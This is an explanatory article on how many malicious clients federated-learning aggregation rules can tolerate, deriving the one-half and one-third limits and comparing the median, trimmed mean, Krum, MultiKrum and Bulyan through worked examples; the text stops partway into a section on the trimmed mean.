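# How Many Malicious Clients a Federated Aggregation Rule Can Tolerate, and Where the One-Third Limit Comes From

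## What it means to tolerate malicious clients

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants hold and do not share. Each participant, or client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them into a new version of the model. Hospitals can train a model together this way while patient records stay on their own machines, and consumer applications do the same across thousands of phones.

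The server never sees the data, so it cannot directly check whether a client computed its changes honestly. Some clients may be broken or belong to an attacker. Researchers have studied for about a decade how many such clients a system can tolerate before training fails, and their answers include half of the clients, a third, a quarter and none. Most of these answers are compatible because they are for different goals and assumptions.

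### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does on some data. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each training step moves the parameters the opposite way. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) introduced the most common federated procedure, federated averaging. It makes three changes to ordinary gradient descent, which *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) separates: only some clients take part in each round, each works on samples of its data, and each takes several steps before it reports back. One round, as Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, write it out,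 goes like this:

1. The server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model, x.
2. Each client copies x and takes K training steps. In each step it draws a data point, computes the gradient g there, and moves its copy by −γg, where γ is a small step size.
3. The client subtracts x from the model it ended with and sends the difference, u. This vector is its update.
4. The server feeds all the updates into an aggregation rule, which turns them into one vector, and adds a multiple of that vector to x.

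In federated averaging, the aggregation rule is the mean. Much of the theory simplifies the rest of the procedure by assuming that every client takes part in every round and takes a single gradient step, so that an update amounts to a gradient. With or without these simplifications, step 4 works the same however a client produced its u. A client can therefore skip the training and send any vector, in which case the defence depends on the aggregation rule.

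### One false number among ten

In a simple example, ten clients train a model with a single parameter. Nine are honest and send 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which add up to 9 and have a mean of 1.0. An attacker controls the tenth client and wants the average of all ten values to be −50. The attacker solves (9 + v)/10 = −50 and sends v = −509. To make the average any other target T, the attacker sends 10T − 9.

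Averaging tolerates zero malicious clients, even in a system of 100 clients and even with unequal weights. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single malicious client can control the result of any rule of the form λ₁V₁ + … + λₙVₙ, where the V's are the updates and the λ's are fixed non-zero weights. To make the result equal a chosen vector U, the last client sends (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁)/λₙ. The server could prevent this by setting λₙ to zero, but it would have to know which client to exclude. An attacker who cannot see the other updates cannot hit a target exactly, but can still push the average as far as desired by sending a large enough update.

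By contrast, the tenth client can move the median only between 0.95 and 1.05. The median of ten numbers is the midpoint of the fifth and sixth after sorting. These are 0.9 and 1.0 if the tenth client sends −509, and 1.0 and 1.1 if it sends +509. If the attacker also takes over the clients that held 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and sends −509 from all four, the median is still 0.95. That is within the range of the six remaining honest values, although their mean is now 1.15. Blanchard and colleagues note that the median always lies between honest values when fewer than half of the numbers are false, because the false numbers alone cannot fill either half of the sorted list.

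### The Byzantine client

The literature calls malicious clients Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, list causes of such behavior other than malice, such as software and hardware bugs, alongside poisoned data and attackers who control part of the network. Under the usual definition, all Byzantine clients nevertheless have an attacker's powers. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, they have full knowledge of the system, including the aggregation rule and the vectors that the other clients send, and they can coordinate.

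This assumption is pessimistic for good reasons. The server knows neither how many clients are Byzantine nor which ones they are (*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, 2025), so it cannot fit its defence to the fault. Harmful updates can also look normal. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, analyse attacks that hide small shifts inside the ordinary noise of honest gradients. These shifts add up even though no single round looks wrong, and a filter tuned to catch values like −509 would let them through. A bound that holds for arbitrary vectors covers the broken phone, the known attacks and any that nobody has thought of yet.

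A worst-case limit is little help in predicting the effect of ordinary failures. A method whose guarantee covers at most 33 malicious clients out of 100 might fail against 34, but it would probably still work if 34 clients merely had flat batteries.

A Byzantine client cannot take over the server, tamper with honest clients' messages or pose as another client. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) also assumes that it cannot see honest clients' communications, which makes it a weaker attacker than the one Blanchard and colleagues consider. Karimireddy and colleagues add that the set of Byzantine clients must stay the same throughout training, because no algorithm would converge to the optimum if a different group could turn malicious every round. One person who registers fifty fake clients counts as fifty Byzantine clients. To address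 this, Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance.

### Two ways of counting

Of the n clients, the designer assumes that at most f are Byzantine and at least n − f are honest. The designer does not measure f from the running system. The breakdown point is the fraction f/n at which a method, or every possible method, loses its guarantee. It can never exceed one half.

Some papers divide the number of malicious clients, f, by the number of honest clients, n − f, instead of by the total, n. Gupta, Doan and Vaidya (2021), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy*, prove a guarantee under the condition f/(n − f) ≤ μ/(3L), where μ and L are constants that describe the curvature of the loss. Since μ is never larger than L, the right-hand side is at most 1/3. This allows at most one malicious client for every three honest ones, or a quarter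 of the total. In a system of 100 clients, the limit is therefore at most 25, not the 33 that would result from reading 1/3 as a fraction of all clients.

If f of n clients are malicious, the malicious fraction is p = f/n, and the number of malicious clients per honest one is r = f/(n − f). Then p = r/(1 + r) and r = p/(1 − p).

| Share of all clients (p) | Malicious per honest client (r) | In a system of 100 clients |
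|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | 50 malicious, 50 honest |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | about 33 malicious, 67 honest |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 25 malicious, 75 honest |
| 1/5 | 1/4 | 20 malicious, 80 honest |

One third of all clients therefore means one malicious client for every two honest ones.

If a robust rule weights each client by the size of its dataset, the breakdown point is a share of the data rather than a share of the clients. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) points this out for groups of hospitals. A single malicious hospital with more than half of the records would then exceed a one-half limit.

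### Four goals behind one word

Even with the counting settled, "tolerates f malicious clients" can describe at least four different achievements.

The least demanding requirement is that the aggregate stays bounded, so that no attack can move it arbitrarily far. Classical robust statistics required little more than this, according to Karimireddy and colleagues, and a bounded aggregate can still be inaccurate. They give the example of an odd number of honest clients, each of which sends +1 or −1 with equal probability. The true mean is 0, but the median is always +1 or −1, so it is off by 1 even with no attacker, however many clients there are.

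When a model has more than one parameter, the limit also depends on where the aggregate must stay. Suppose three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median of each coordinate is 0, and the resulting vector (0, 0, 0) is not a weighted average of the three. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Milentijević and colleagues, 2026) compares the limits that follow from different requirements. If the output must always be a weighted average of honest updates, the number of malicious clients must be below n/(d + 1), where n is the number of clients and d is the number of parameters. With 100 clients, that allows 33 malicious ones for two parameters and none for 99 or more, which includes any real neural network. The paper's weaker requirement takes the smallest ball that contains all the honest updates and lets the output lie anywhere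 within about 1.4 times its radius from its centre. This requirement can be met whenever a majority of clients are honest, so up to 49 of the 100 can be malicious.

A bounded aggregate in each round does not guarantee a good final model, because small errors can accumulate. A stronger goal is for training to end near a good model. The average loss over all clients is meaningless when some of them can invent their data, so the target becomes the average loss of the honest clients. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm (f, ε)-resilient if its final model has an honest loss within ε of the minimum. In *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization*, Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) use the same term when the final model lies within distance ε of the best one. The two values of ε are not interchangeable, because multiplying every loss by ten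 makes the gap in loss ten times larger but does not move the best model. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) lists further variants.

More training often fails to remove this ε. In the error bound in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, one part shrinks over the rounds, but another remains and is proportional to the tolerated share of malicious clients in each round's sample. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that rules using only the current round's updates cannot avoid some leftover error when gradients are noisy.

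Exact fault-tolerance means that training finds the model that minimises the honest clients' loss, as if the malicious clients had never joined. Liu and colleagues state that this is possible if and only if the system has 2f-redundancy, meaning that any n − 2f honest clients, taken together, have the same best model as all the honest clients. With n = 100 and f = 25, any 50 honest clients would need to have the same best model as all 75. This condition holds when all clients' data come from the same distribution. Liu and colleagues consider it hard to achieve in noisy real systems, so they propose the approximate version.

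In Gupta and colleagues' method, the server discards the f updates farthest from the current model and averages the rest. Under 2f-redundancy and the ratio condition above, training reaches the exact optimum if clients compute exact gradients. If they estimate gradients from samples, as nearly all do in practice, training is guaranteed to reach only a neighbourhood of the optimum, which widens with the noise and with the ratio of malicious to honest clients. The limit on f is the same in both cases. In *Resilient Two-Time-Scale Local Stochastic Gradient Descent for Byzantine Federated Learning*, Dutta and Doan (2024) recovered the exact optimum for noisy gradients, under the same ratio condition, by having each client keep a running average of its gradients.

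Agreement is a different goal, which requires all honest parties to end with the same model. A trusted server provides it automatically by sending everyone the same thing. Without a server, clients exchange updates directly, and a malicious client can equivocate, that is, send different vectors to different recipients. Gillespie (2026), in *Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus*, observes that honest participants may then filter out different clients and end up with different models, even though each applies a robust rule. Gillespie's protocol restores agreement, and in a prototype with three Byzantine nodes out of ten, the honest copies matched byte for byte. But the guarantee is "consistency, not accuracy". The quality of the shared model depends on the aggregation rule and its separate tolerance limit.

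The ten clients from before illustrate the whole list. Each honest client holds its number a as data and has the loss ½(x − a)², so the best model for the nine honest clients is the mean of their numbers, x = 1.0. The server takes the median of the gradients, and the tenth client pushes x downward as hard as it can in every round. Training settles at x = 0.95. The aggregate stays bounded and the model is close to the best one, but more rounds will not remove the error of 0.05, so exact fault-tolerance fails. Agreement holds because every client receives 0.95 from the server.

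Without a server, the clients send one another their numbers and each computes its own median. The tenth client sends −509 to four of the honest clients and +509 to the other five, so four end with 0.95 and five with 1.05. Each result is as close to 1.0 as before, but the honest clients no longer agree. They could restore agreement by ignoring all messages and setting x = 0, which works against any number of attackers, but they would learn nothing. If all nine had started with the value 1.0, the median would have been exactly the optimum.

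Does this system tolerate one malicious client in ten? The question has no answer until somebody names the goal.

### What a bound has to specify

The goal is the first of five things to settle before applying a quoted limit to a particular system. The order matters because each answer can lower the limit allowed by the earlier ones.

1. What must survive: a bounded aggregate, a nearly optimal model, the exact honest optimum, or agreement?
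2. Which aggregation rule does the server use, and does it weight clients by their data? The plain average has a limit of zero whatever the other answers are.
3. How much do honest clients' data differ? The wider the differences, the easier it is for a false update to pass as an unusual honest one.
4. Is there a server that everyone can trust? If not, clients can equivocate, and Liu and colleagues' way of simulating the server among the clients requires f < n/3.
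5. Who takes part in each round? The robustness condition applies to the clients active in that round and not to the whole population, as *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) stresses. A small random sample can contain a malicious majority even when the population is mostly honest.

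## Start with the upper limit: fewer than half

No aggregation rule can guarantee a useful result once half of the clients may be malicious. Suppose that 50 of 100 clients send 0, the other 50 send 10, and the server must return a value within 1 of the mean of the honest clients' values. If the clients that sent 0 are honest, the output must lie between −1 and 1. If the clients that sent 10 are honest, it must lie between 9 and 11. The server receives the same hundred numbers in both cases, so it returns the same value, which falls outside the required range in at least one of them.

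Allowing a larger error ε does not help, because the attacker can move the two clients' minima further apart. Liu and colleagues prove this with two clients, one of them malicious. The malicious client acts as though it had the honest client's loss function, shifted so that its minimum lies a little more than 2ε away. No point is within ε of both minima, so no deterministic algorithm can be guaranteed to end within ε of the honest optimum, however large ε is. Replacing each client with a block of 50 extends the result to 100 clients, 50 of them malicious. A guarantee against more than 50 malicious clients would also have to cover 50, so it is impossible too.

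More rounds of training would not expose the attacker, who can answer every request exactly as an honest client with the shifted loss would. Choosing between the two groups at random would not solve the problem either. The probabilities of landing near 0 and near 10 add up to at most 1, so in one of the two cases the server fails at least half of the time. To identify the honest group reliably, the server would need outside information, such as trusted data of its own.

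With 100 clients, the limit is therefore 49 at best. The median reaches it if the goal is only to keep the error bounded.

### The breakdown point in statistics

Statisticians found the same limit decades before federated learning existed. Hampel (1971), in *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness*, defined the breakdown point of an estimator, an idea from Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis. The thesis used linear approximations to describe how a little contamination shifts an estimate, and Hampel needed some indication of how far to trust them. Hampel (2005), in *Discussion of "Breakdown and Groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*, recalls choosing the simplest one, the distance at which the estimate can grow without bound. By Hampel's rule of thumb, the approximations are very accurate up to a quarter of that distance and still usable somewhat beyond half of it.

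Donoho and Huber gave the standard definition of the breakdown point for finite samples in 1983. If an attacker replaces k of n numbers, the breakdown point is the smallest fraction k/n at which the attacker can push the estimate arbitrarily far. For 100 numbers, it is 1/100 for the mean and 50/100 for the median. Some authors describe the same behaviour by the largest fraction at which the attacker still can't do this. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, therefore gives 0 for the mean, and the same formula gives 49/100 for the median.

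The classical proof that no estimator can withstand corruption of half its inputs assumes translation equivariance, meaning that adding a constant to every number adds the same constant to the estimate. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, illustrate it with the sample 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ, 1.3 + λ. Suppose that replacing three of the six numbers could move the estimate by at most c, whatever the value of λ. Replacing the last three numbers with 1.5, 1.8 and 1.3 gives a sample that contains each of those values twice, so the original estimate is within c of the estimate for this doubled sample. Replacing the first three numbers with 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ instead gives the doubled sample shifted by λ, so the original estimate is also within c of a value λ higher. The original estimate cannot be within c of both values when λ exceeds 2c, so no such c exists.

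If 1.5 + λ becomes 1.51 + λ, the two halves no longer match exactly, and Davies and Gather note that an equivariant estimator could use this mismatch to avoid breaking down. A federated server cannot rely on such a mismatch, because a Byzantine client can copy the honest updates exactly.

Without equivariance, the classical limit disappears. An estimator that always returns 0 has a breakdown point of 1, and so does one that clips its result to a range known in advance. Hampel did not consider equivariance an essential part of the definition. The impossibility result of Liu and colleagues does not assume equivariance, because it requires the output to be close to the honest optimum wherever that optimum lies, which already excludes such estimators. If a server clips the aggregate to a known range, the aggregate stays bounded against any number of attackers but can still be wrong by the full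 width of the range.

One third also appears in this older literature, where it comes from a stricter kind of equivariance. An affine-equivariant estimator must follow the data when they are stretched or rotated as well as shifted. Davies and Gather report that, for some samples in k dimensions, no such estimator can have a breakdown point above 1/(k + 1), which is one third in the plane. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) describes an affine-equivariant generalisation of the median whose breakdown point can be as high as 1/3 under symmetry. A server that takes the median of each coordinate gives up affine equivariance but keeps the limit of one half.

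### The error that remains below one half

An aggregate can be badly wrong well below the breakdown point, and the robustness coefficient κ measures by how much. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, call a rule (f, κ)-robust if it meets the following condition for every list of n updates and every choice of n − f of them as the honest ones:

(distance from the output to the honest mean)² ≤ κ × honest variance

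The words "every choice" carry the weight here, because one output has to be good enough for all the possibilities at once.

This leads to a lower bound on κ for every rule. Suppose n − f clients send 0 and f clients send 1. With n = 100 and f = 40, 60 clients send 0 and 40 send 1. If the 60 clients that sent 0 are the honest ones, their variance is zero, so the permitted error is also zero and the server must return exactly 0.

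But perhaps the 40 clients that sent 1 are honest, along with 20 of those that sent 0, and the other 40 zeros come from the attacker. The honest mean is then 40/60, or 2/3. The server has received the same updates, so it still returns 0, and its squared error is 4/9. That is twice the honest variance, which is (2/3)(1/3) = 2/9, so no rule can have a κ below 2 when 40 of 100 clients may be malicious.

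For general n and f, this second set of honest clients consists of f ones and n − 2f zeros:

- honest mean: f/(n − f)
- squared error of the output 0: f²/(n − f)²
- honest variance: f(n − 2f)/(n − f)²

Dividing the squared error by the variance gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). The same example yields the limit of one half. At f = n/2, the honest clients all sent 1, so the server would have to return both exactly 0 and exactly 1, which is impossible.

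Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, sharpen the definition by giving each rule a single coefficient, κ*, the largest ratio of squared error to honest variance over all possible inputs. They exclude cases where both quantities are zero. The lower bound still holds, because a rule that returned anything other than 0 when the honest inputs were all 0 would have positive error and zero variance, making its κ* infinite. They trace similar bounds to older work on robust estimation, including Donoho and Huber's.

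For 100 clients, the bound takes these values:

| Malicious clients tolerated (f) | Smallest possible κ | Error in honest standard deviations |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 | 10/80 = 0.125 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 20/60 ≈ 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 33 | 33/34 ≈ 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 40 | 40/20 = 2 | 1.41 |
| 49 | 49/2 = 24.5 | 4.95 |

The last column is the square root of κ. A system that tolerates 49 malicious clients meets the definition of robustness, but in the worst case its aggregate is about five honest standard deviations from the honest mean. Going from 40 to 49 malicious clients increases the error far more than going from 10 to 40. These values are lower bounds on the worst-case error, and a particular rule can do much worse.

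The bound equals 1 exactly when f = n − 2f, that is, when n = 3f. At that point, the best squared error that any rule could guarantee is as large as the honest variance. Picking one honest client at random and using its update would do equally well on average, since the honest variance is by definition the average squared distance of an honest update from the mean. (No server can carry this out, as it would have to know who is honest.)

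The one-third limit comes from requiring κ to be below 1, and that threshold is arbitrary. The bound doesn't change suddenly there, rising only from 0.97 with 33 malicious clients to 1.06 with 34. For a general ceiling c, the condition f/(n − 2f) < c becomes f/n < c/(1 + 2c). Requiring κ to be below 1/2 gives a limit of one quarter, and accepting anything below 2 gives two fifths.

The bound is relative to the honest variance, so its practical importance depends on how much honest clients' gradients differ. For gradient descent with exact gradients, Allouah and colleagues show that the squared size of the honest gradient at the final model is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks with the number of rounds, where G² is an upper bound on the honest variance. If honest clients always send the same gradient, which is not the case in most systems, G is zero and any finite κ is good enough.

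### When the exact optimum is within reach

Gupta and Vaidya (2020) answered it in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*. They proved that 2f-redundancy is necessary and sufficient when losses are convex and differentiable. This condition requires any n − 2f honest clients to have the same best model as the whole honest group. *Byzantine fault-tolerant distributed set intersection with redundancy* (2024) extends the condition to networks without a server.

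The number 2f arises because the server can disregard up to f clients as suspects but may pick the wrong ones. If it does, f malicious clients remain among the n − f it trusts, leaving only n − 2f honest clients to identify the answer. Gupta and Vaidya point to the same count in error-correcting codes. In Reed–Solomon codes, for instance, a message of n symbols can be recovered despite t wrong ones because any n − 2t correct symbols determine it.

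With 100 clients and f = 10, any 80 of the 90 honest clients must determine the optimum. With f = 33, any 34 of 67 must do so, and with f = 49, any 2 of 51. The redundancy requirement does not lower the limit of 49, but it becomes harder to meet as f grows, because smaller groups of honest clients must hold enough information to determine the optimum.

To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that 75 of 100 clients are honest and that each honest client has the loss ½(x − a)², with a = 0 for 50 of them and a = 3 for the other 25. The best model for all 75 is the average of their a values, x = 1, but the best model for the 50 with a = 0 is x = 0. Since 50 is n − 2f, redundancy fails by a distance of 1. Suppose also that the 25 malicious clients behave as honest clients with a = −3 would.

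The server sees 25 clients at −3, 50 at 0 and 25 at 3. The honest optimum is 1 if the clients at −3 are malicious and −1 if the clients at 3 are. Both cases have 25 attackers, and the server can't tell which case it is in. Whatever it returns is at least 1 away from one of the two optima. The best choice is x = 0, which is exactly 1 away from both.

Liu and colleagues use this construction for their general proof. They take any group of n − 2f honest clients whose optimum differs from that of all the honest clients, and let the attacker place a mirror image of the honest optimum on the other side. They also give the server every client's complete loss function, which makes the result stronger because a server that receives only gradients has less information.

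For convex losses, redundancy requires a single model that is best for every honest client on its own. To see why, consider a group of n − 2f honest clients, and swap one member, i, for an honest client j from outside the group. If both groups have the same best model, the gradients in each group add up to zero there, so i and j must have the same gradient at that point. This holds for any pair of honest clients, so all their gradients there are equal, and since they add up to zero, each one is zero. When a client's loss is convex, a zero gradient means that the model is best for that client. In the example with the loss ½(x − a)², exact recovery would require every honest client to have the same a.

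Clients with different data can still satisfy this if each has only part of the answer. Liu and colleagues give an example with six clients, one of them malicious, who fit a model with two parameters. Each client has one linear equation, which is solved by a whole line of parameter pairs, so no client can find the answer alone. Without noise, all the honest clients' lines pass through the point (1, 1), and the example is designed so that any four clients determine it.

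### Settling for an approximate optimum

Measurement noise shifts the lines in this example, so they no longer meet at one point. Liu and colleagues therefore relax the condition to (2f, ε)-redundancy, which requires the optimum of any n − 2f or more honest clients to lie within ε of the optimum of n − f honest clients that include them. For their noisy data, ε is 0.089. In the example with the values 0 and 3, ε is 1 because leaving out the 25 threes moves the optimum from 1 to 0.

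No deterministic algorithm can guarantee a result within ε of the honest optimum unless the losses have (2f, ε)-redundancy. If they do have it, an algorithm can guarantee a result within 2ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Every client sends its whole loss function to the server.
2. For each group of n − f clients, the server finds the best model. It then measures how far this model lies from the optimum of each subgroup of n − 2f, and records the largest distance.
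3. The server picks the group with the smallest such distance and returns its best model.

At least one group is entirely honest, and its recorded distance is at most ε, so the winning group's distance is also at most ε. The winning group may contain malicious clients, but it shares at least n − 2f members with the honest group. The winner's model is within ε of the optimum of those shared members, and that optimum is within ε of the honest optimum, so the winner's model is within 2ε of the honest optimum.

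In the example with 25 clients at −3, 50 at 0 and 25 at 3, the winning group contains all 50 zeros, 12 clients from one side and 13 from the other. Its best model is 0.04 or −0.04, depending on how the server breaks the tie. The honest optimum is 1, so the error is 0.96 or 1.04. Both are within the guaranteed bound of 2, but the second exceeds 1. When ε is zero, the result is exact despite the factor of 2.

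This algorithm takes too much computation to run on a real system. With n = 100 and f = 25, the server would have to compare about 2 × 10²³ groups, each with about 5 × 10¹⁹ subgroups. In their experiment with six clients, Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary gradient descent with two robust rules. When the malicious client reversed its gradients, training ended 0.024 from the honest optimum with a rule that drops the largest gradient, and 0.017 from it with a trimmed mean. Random vectors from that client did less damage. All the errors were below ε, but testing two simple attacks doesn't establish the worst case.

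If the losses have no useful redundancy, a majority of honest clients still allows some guarantee. Gupta and Vaidya assume that losses are never negative, which is true of most losses in machine learning. Their server finds the n − f clients whose combined loss can be made smallest and returns the best model for that group. Some set containing all but at most f of the honest clients then has a total loss at this model no higher than the lowest total that all the honest clients could achieve together.

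In the running example, the server would choose the zeros and either the threes or the minus threes, since both combinations have the lowest total loss, 75. If it chooses the minus threes, it returns x = −1. The 50 honest zeros then have a total loss of 25, which is below 75, so the guarantee holds. But the 25 honest clients at 3 have a total loss of 200, compared with 50 at the honest optimum.

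## Find the limit of the aggregation rule

The best aggregation rules tolerate up to 49 malicious clients out of 100. Other common rules tolerate up to 48 or 24. Rules with the same limit can differ greatly in accuracy below it. Each limit comes from counting the honest updates that are certain to influence the result.

### Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean

The simplest robust rules treat each parameter of the model separately. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) brought two of them into this field from classical statistics. One is the coordinate-wise median, for which the server takes the median of the n values in each coordinate. The other is the trimmed mean, which takes three steps in each coordinate:

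1. Sort the n values.
2. Discard the f smallest and the f largest.
3. Average the n − 2f that remain.

Both rules need n > 2f. Otherwise, the honest values might not form the majority that the median needs, and the trimmed mean would have no values left to average. A false value can survive the trimming only if it lies between two honest ones, because there are at most f − 1 other false values, so the f values discarded at each end must include at least one honest value.

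### Geometric median

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all n updates. In one dimension it is the ordinary median. In higher dimensions it has no general formula, so the server approximates it:

1. Start from a guess.
2. Average the updates, giving each a weight inversely proportional to its distance from the guess.
3. Use this average as the next guess, and repeat until it stops moving.

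This rule also needs n > 2f. Suppose the estimate were a large distance D from the honest updates. Moving it to them would bring it about D closer to each of the n − f honest updates and at most D farther from each of the f malicious ones. The total distance would fall by about (n − 2f)D, so a distant point cannot be the minimum when most clients are honest.

### Krum

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a rule that returns one of the updates it receives. Two colluding clients can defeat the obvious candidate, which picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One client sends a very distant vector, which drags the mean of all the updates away from the honest ones, and the other sends that mean. The server picks the mean because it always minimises the total squared distance.

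Their rule, Krum, prevents this by ignoring distant updates. (The name is that of a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire.) It works as follows:

1. For each update, find the n − f − 2 other updates closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances to them. The sum is the update's score.
3. Return the update with the lowest score.

The returned update may be malicious, so the proof has to show that it is close to honest ones. Up to f of its n − f − 2 neighbours may be malicious, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest neighbours. This number must be positive, so Krum needs n > 2f + 2, and its limit is 48 malicious clients out of 100. The returned update's score is no higher than that of any honest update, which keeps it near its honest neighbours. Allouah and colleagues, in *Fixing by Mixing*, analyse a version that counts one more neighbour and needs only n > 2f.

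MultiKrum computes the same scores as Krum but averages the m lowest-scoring updates, often with m = n − f. With m = 1, it is the same as Krum.

### Bulyan

Krum compares whole vectors, so it can miss a large change in a single parameter. Suppose two honest updates differ by 1 in each of a million coordinates. The squared distance between them is a million. A false update that differs from an honest one by 1,000 in one coordinate, and matches it in all the others, is at the same distance from it.

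Bulyan therefore adds a step that looks at coordinates. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses it on top of Krum:

1. Run Krum, move the update it returns into a selected set, and repeat with the rest until the set holds n − 2f − 2 updates.
2. Take the coordinate-wise median of the selected set.
3. Average the n − 4f − 2 selected updates that are closest to this median.

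Up to f of the selected updates may be malicious, and the median in step 2 needs an honest majority. So n − 2f − 2 must be greater than 2f, which means n ≥ 4f + 3. With 100 clients, the limit is 24. The same condition leaves at least one update to average in step 3. Because of the extra check, Bulyan tolerates only half as many malicious clients as Krum does.

### Trimmed mean and Krum on ten numbers

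Suppose the attacker from the ten-client example now controls three clients. The seven honest ones send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, which have a mean of 1.1 and a variance of 0.04. The three malicious clients all send 0.7. With n = 10 and f = 3, both rules are within their limits.

To compute the trimmed mean, the server discards the three 0.7s and the three highest values (1.2, 1.3 and 1.4), then averages the remaining four to get 0.95.

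Krum scores each value by summing the squared distances to its five closest neighbours. For 0.8, these are the three 0.7s and 0.9, each 0.1 away, and 1.0, which is 0.2 away. The score of 0.8 is 4 × 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.08.

| Value | Krum score |
|---|---:|
| 0.7 (three times) | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 |
| 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 | 0.19 each |
| 1.3 | 0.31 |
| 1.4 | 0.55 |

The server returns 0.8, an honest update but one of the two farthest from the honest mean. The malicious clients got it chosen by placing their updates close to it. Its squared error is 2.25 times the honest variance, compared with 0.56 times for the trimmed mean. MultiKrum with m = 7, using the version of the score with one more neighbour, averages the three 0.7s with 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 to get 0.84, which is only slightly better than Krum's 0.8.

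The plain average of all ten numbers is 0.98, which beats all three robust rules. If the malicious clients had sent −509, the average would have been about −152, while the trimmed mean would still have been 0.95 and Krum would have returned 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (Yi, You and colleagues, 2023) calls attacks from inside the honest range "sneak" attacks and attacks from outside it "siege" attacks. It gives an example in which the server receives the same updates under both attacks, so any rule that beats the average in one case does worse than the average in the other.

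A sneak attack also works on real models. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) trained models on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, while 5 of 25 clients copied one honest client in every round. When clients held different digits, accuracy was 37% with Krum, 64% with the coordinate-wise median and 79% with the geometric median, compared with 93% with plain averaging. When all clients drew from the same data, accuracy stayed above 90% with every rule.

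### How far below the limit the rules differ

The robustness coefficient κ makes it possible to compare rules over all attacks at once. No rule can have a κ below f/(n − 2f), which is 0.33 for 100 clients and f = 20. Allouah and colleagues proved upper bounds for four rules:

| Rule | Upper bound on κ | With n = 100, f = 20 |
|---|---|---:|
| Trimmed mean | 6f(n − f)/(n − 2f)² | 2.67 |
| Krum | 6(n − f)/(n − 2f) | 8.00 |
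| Geometric median, coordinate-wise median | 4(n − f)²/(n − 2f)² | 7.11 |

When malicious clients are rare, the first bound approaches zero, but the others fall only to 6 and 4. A variant of the earlier example with +1 and −1 shows that part of this gap is real. If 49 of 99 honest clients send −1 while the other 50 and a single malicious client send +1, Krum and both medians return 1, although the honest mean is about 0.01. Their κ is therefore at least 0.98, while the lower limit for all rules with one malicious client in 100 is about 0.01. These rules are inaccurate when honest clients disagree because they follow the larger group, even if its majority is slim.

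Bareilles and colleagues showed in 2026 that some of the published bounds were looser than people had thought. For Krum, they reduced the factor 6 to (1 + √2)², or about 5.83, which lowers the upper bound for f = 20 from 8.00 to 7.77. They also raised the lower bound. If 49 clients send 1 and 51 send 0, Krum returns 0. The honest clients may include all 49 that sent 1, so κ ≥ 49/(51 − f), or 1.58 for f = 20. The true value for f = 20 is between 1.58 and 7.77.

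They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. For m = n − f, its κ is at most

(√(n − 2f) + √(2f) + f/√(n − f))² / (n − 2f),

or Krum's upper bound if that is smaller. For f = 20 this gives 4.43. Averaging only a few updates does not improve the guarantee. With 10 malicious clients out of 100, the bound stays at 6.56 until m reaches about 39, then falls to 2.62 at m = 90.

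MultiKrum's κ still cannot get as low as the lower limit for all rules, at least when fewer than a third of clients are malicious. Suppose 20 honest clients send −1, 60 honest clients send 0, and 20 malicious clients send a number just below 1. The malicious updates are slightly closer to the zeros than the −1s are, so MultiKrum gives them better scores. The server then averages the 60 zeros with the 20 malicious updates and gets about 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25. The squared error is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.1875, so κ is at least 1.33, which is four times the limit.

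### The trimmed mean attains the lower limit

Bareilles and colleagues leave open the exact κ values of the trimmed mean and both medians. A short argument shows that the trimmed mean's κ is f/(n − 2f), so no rule has a smaller κ.

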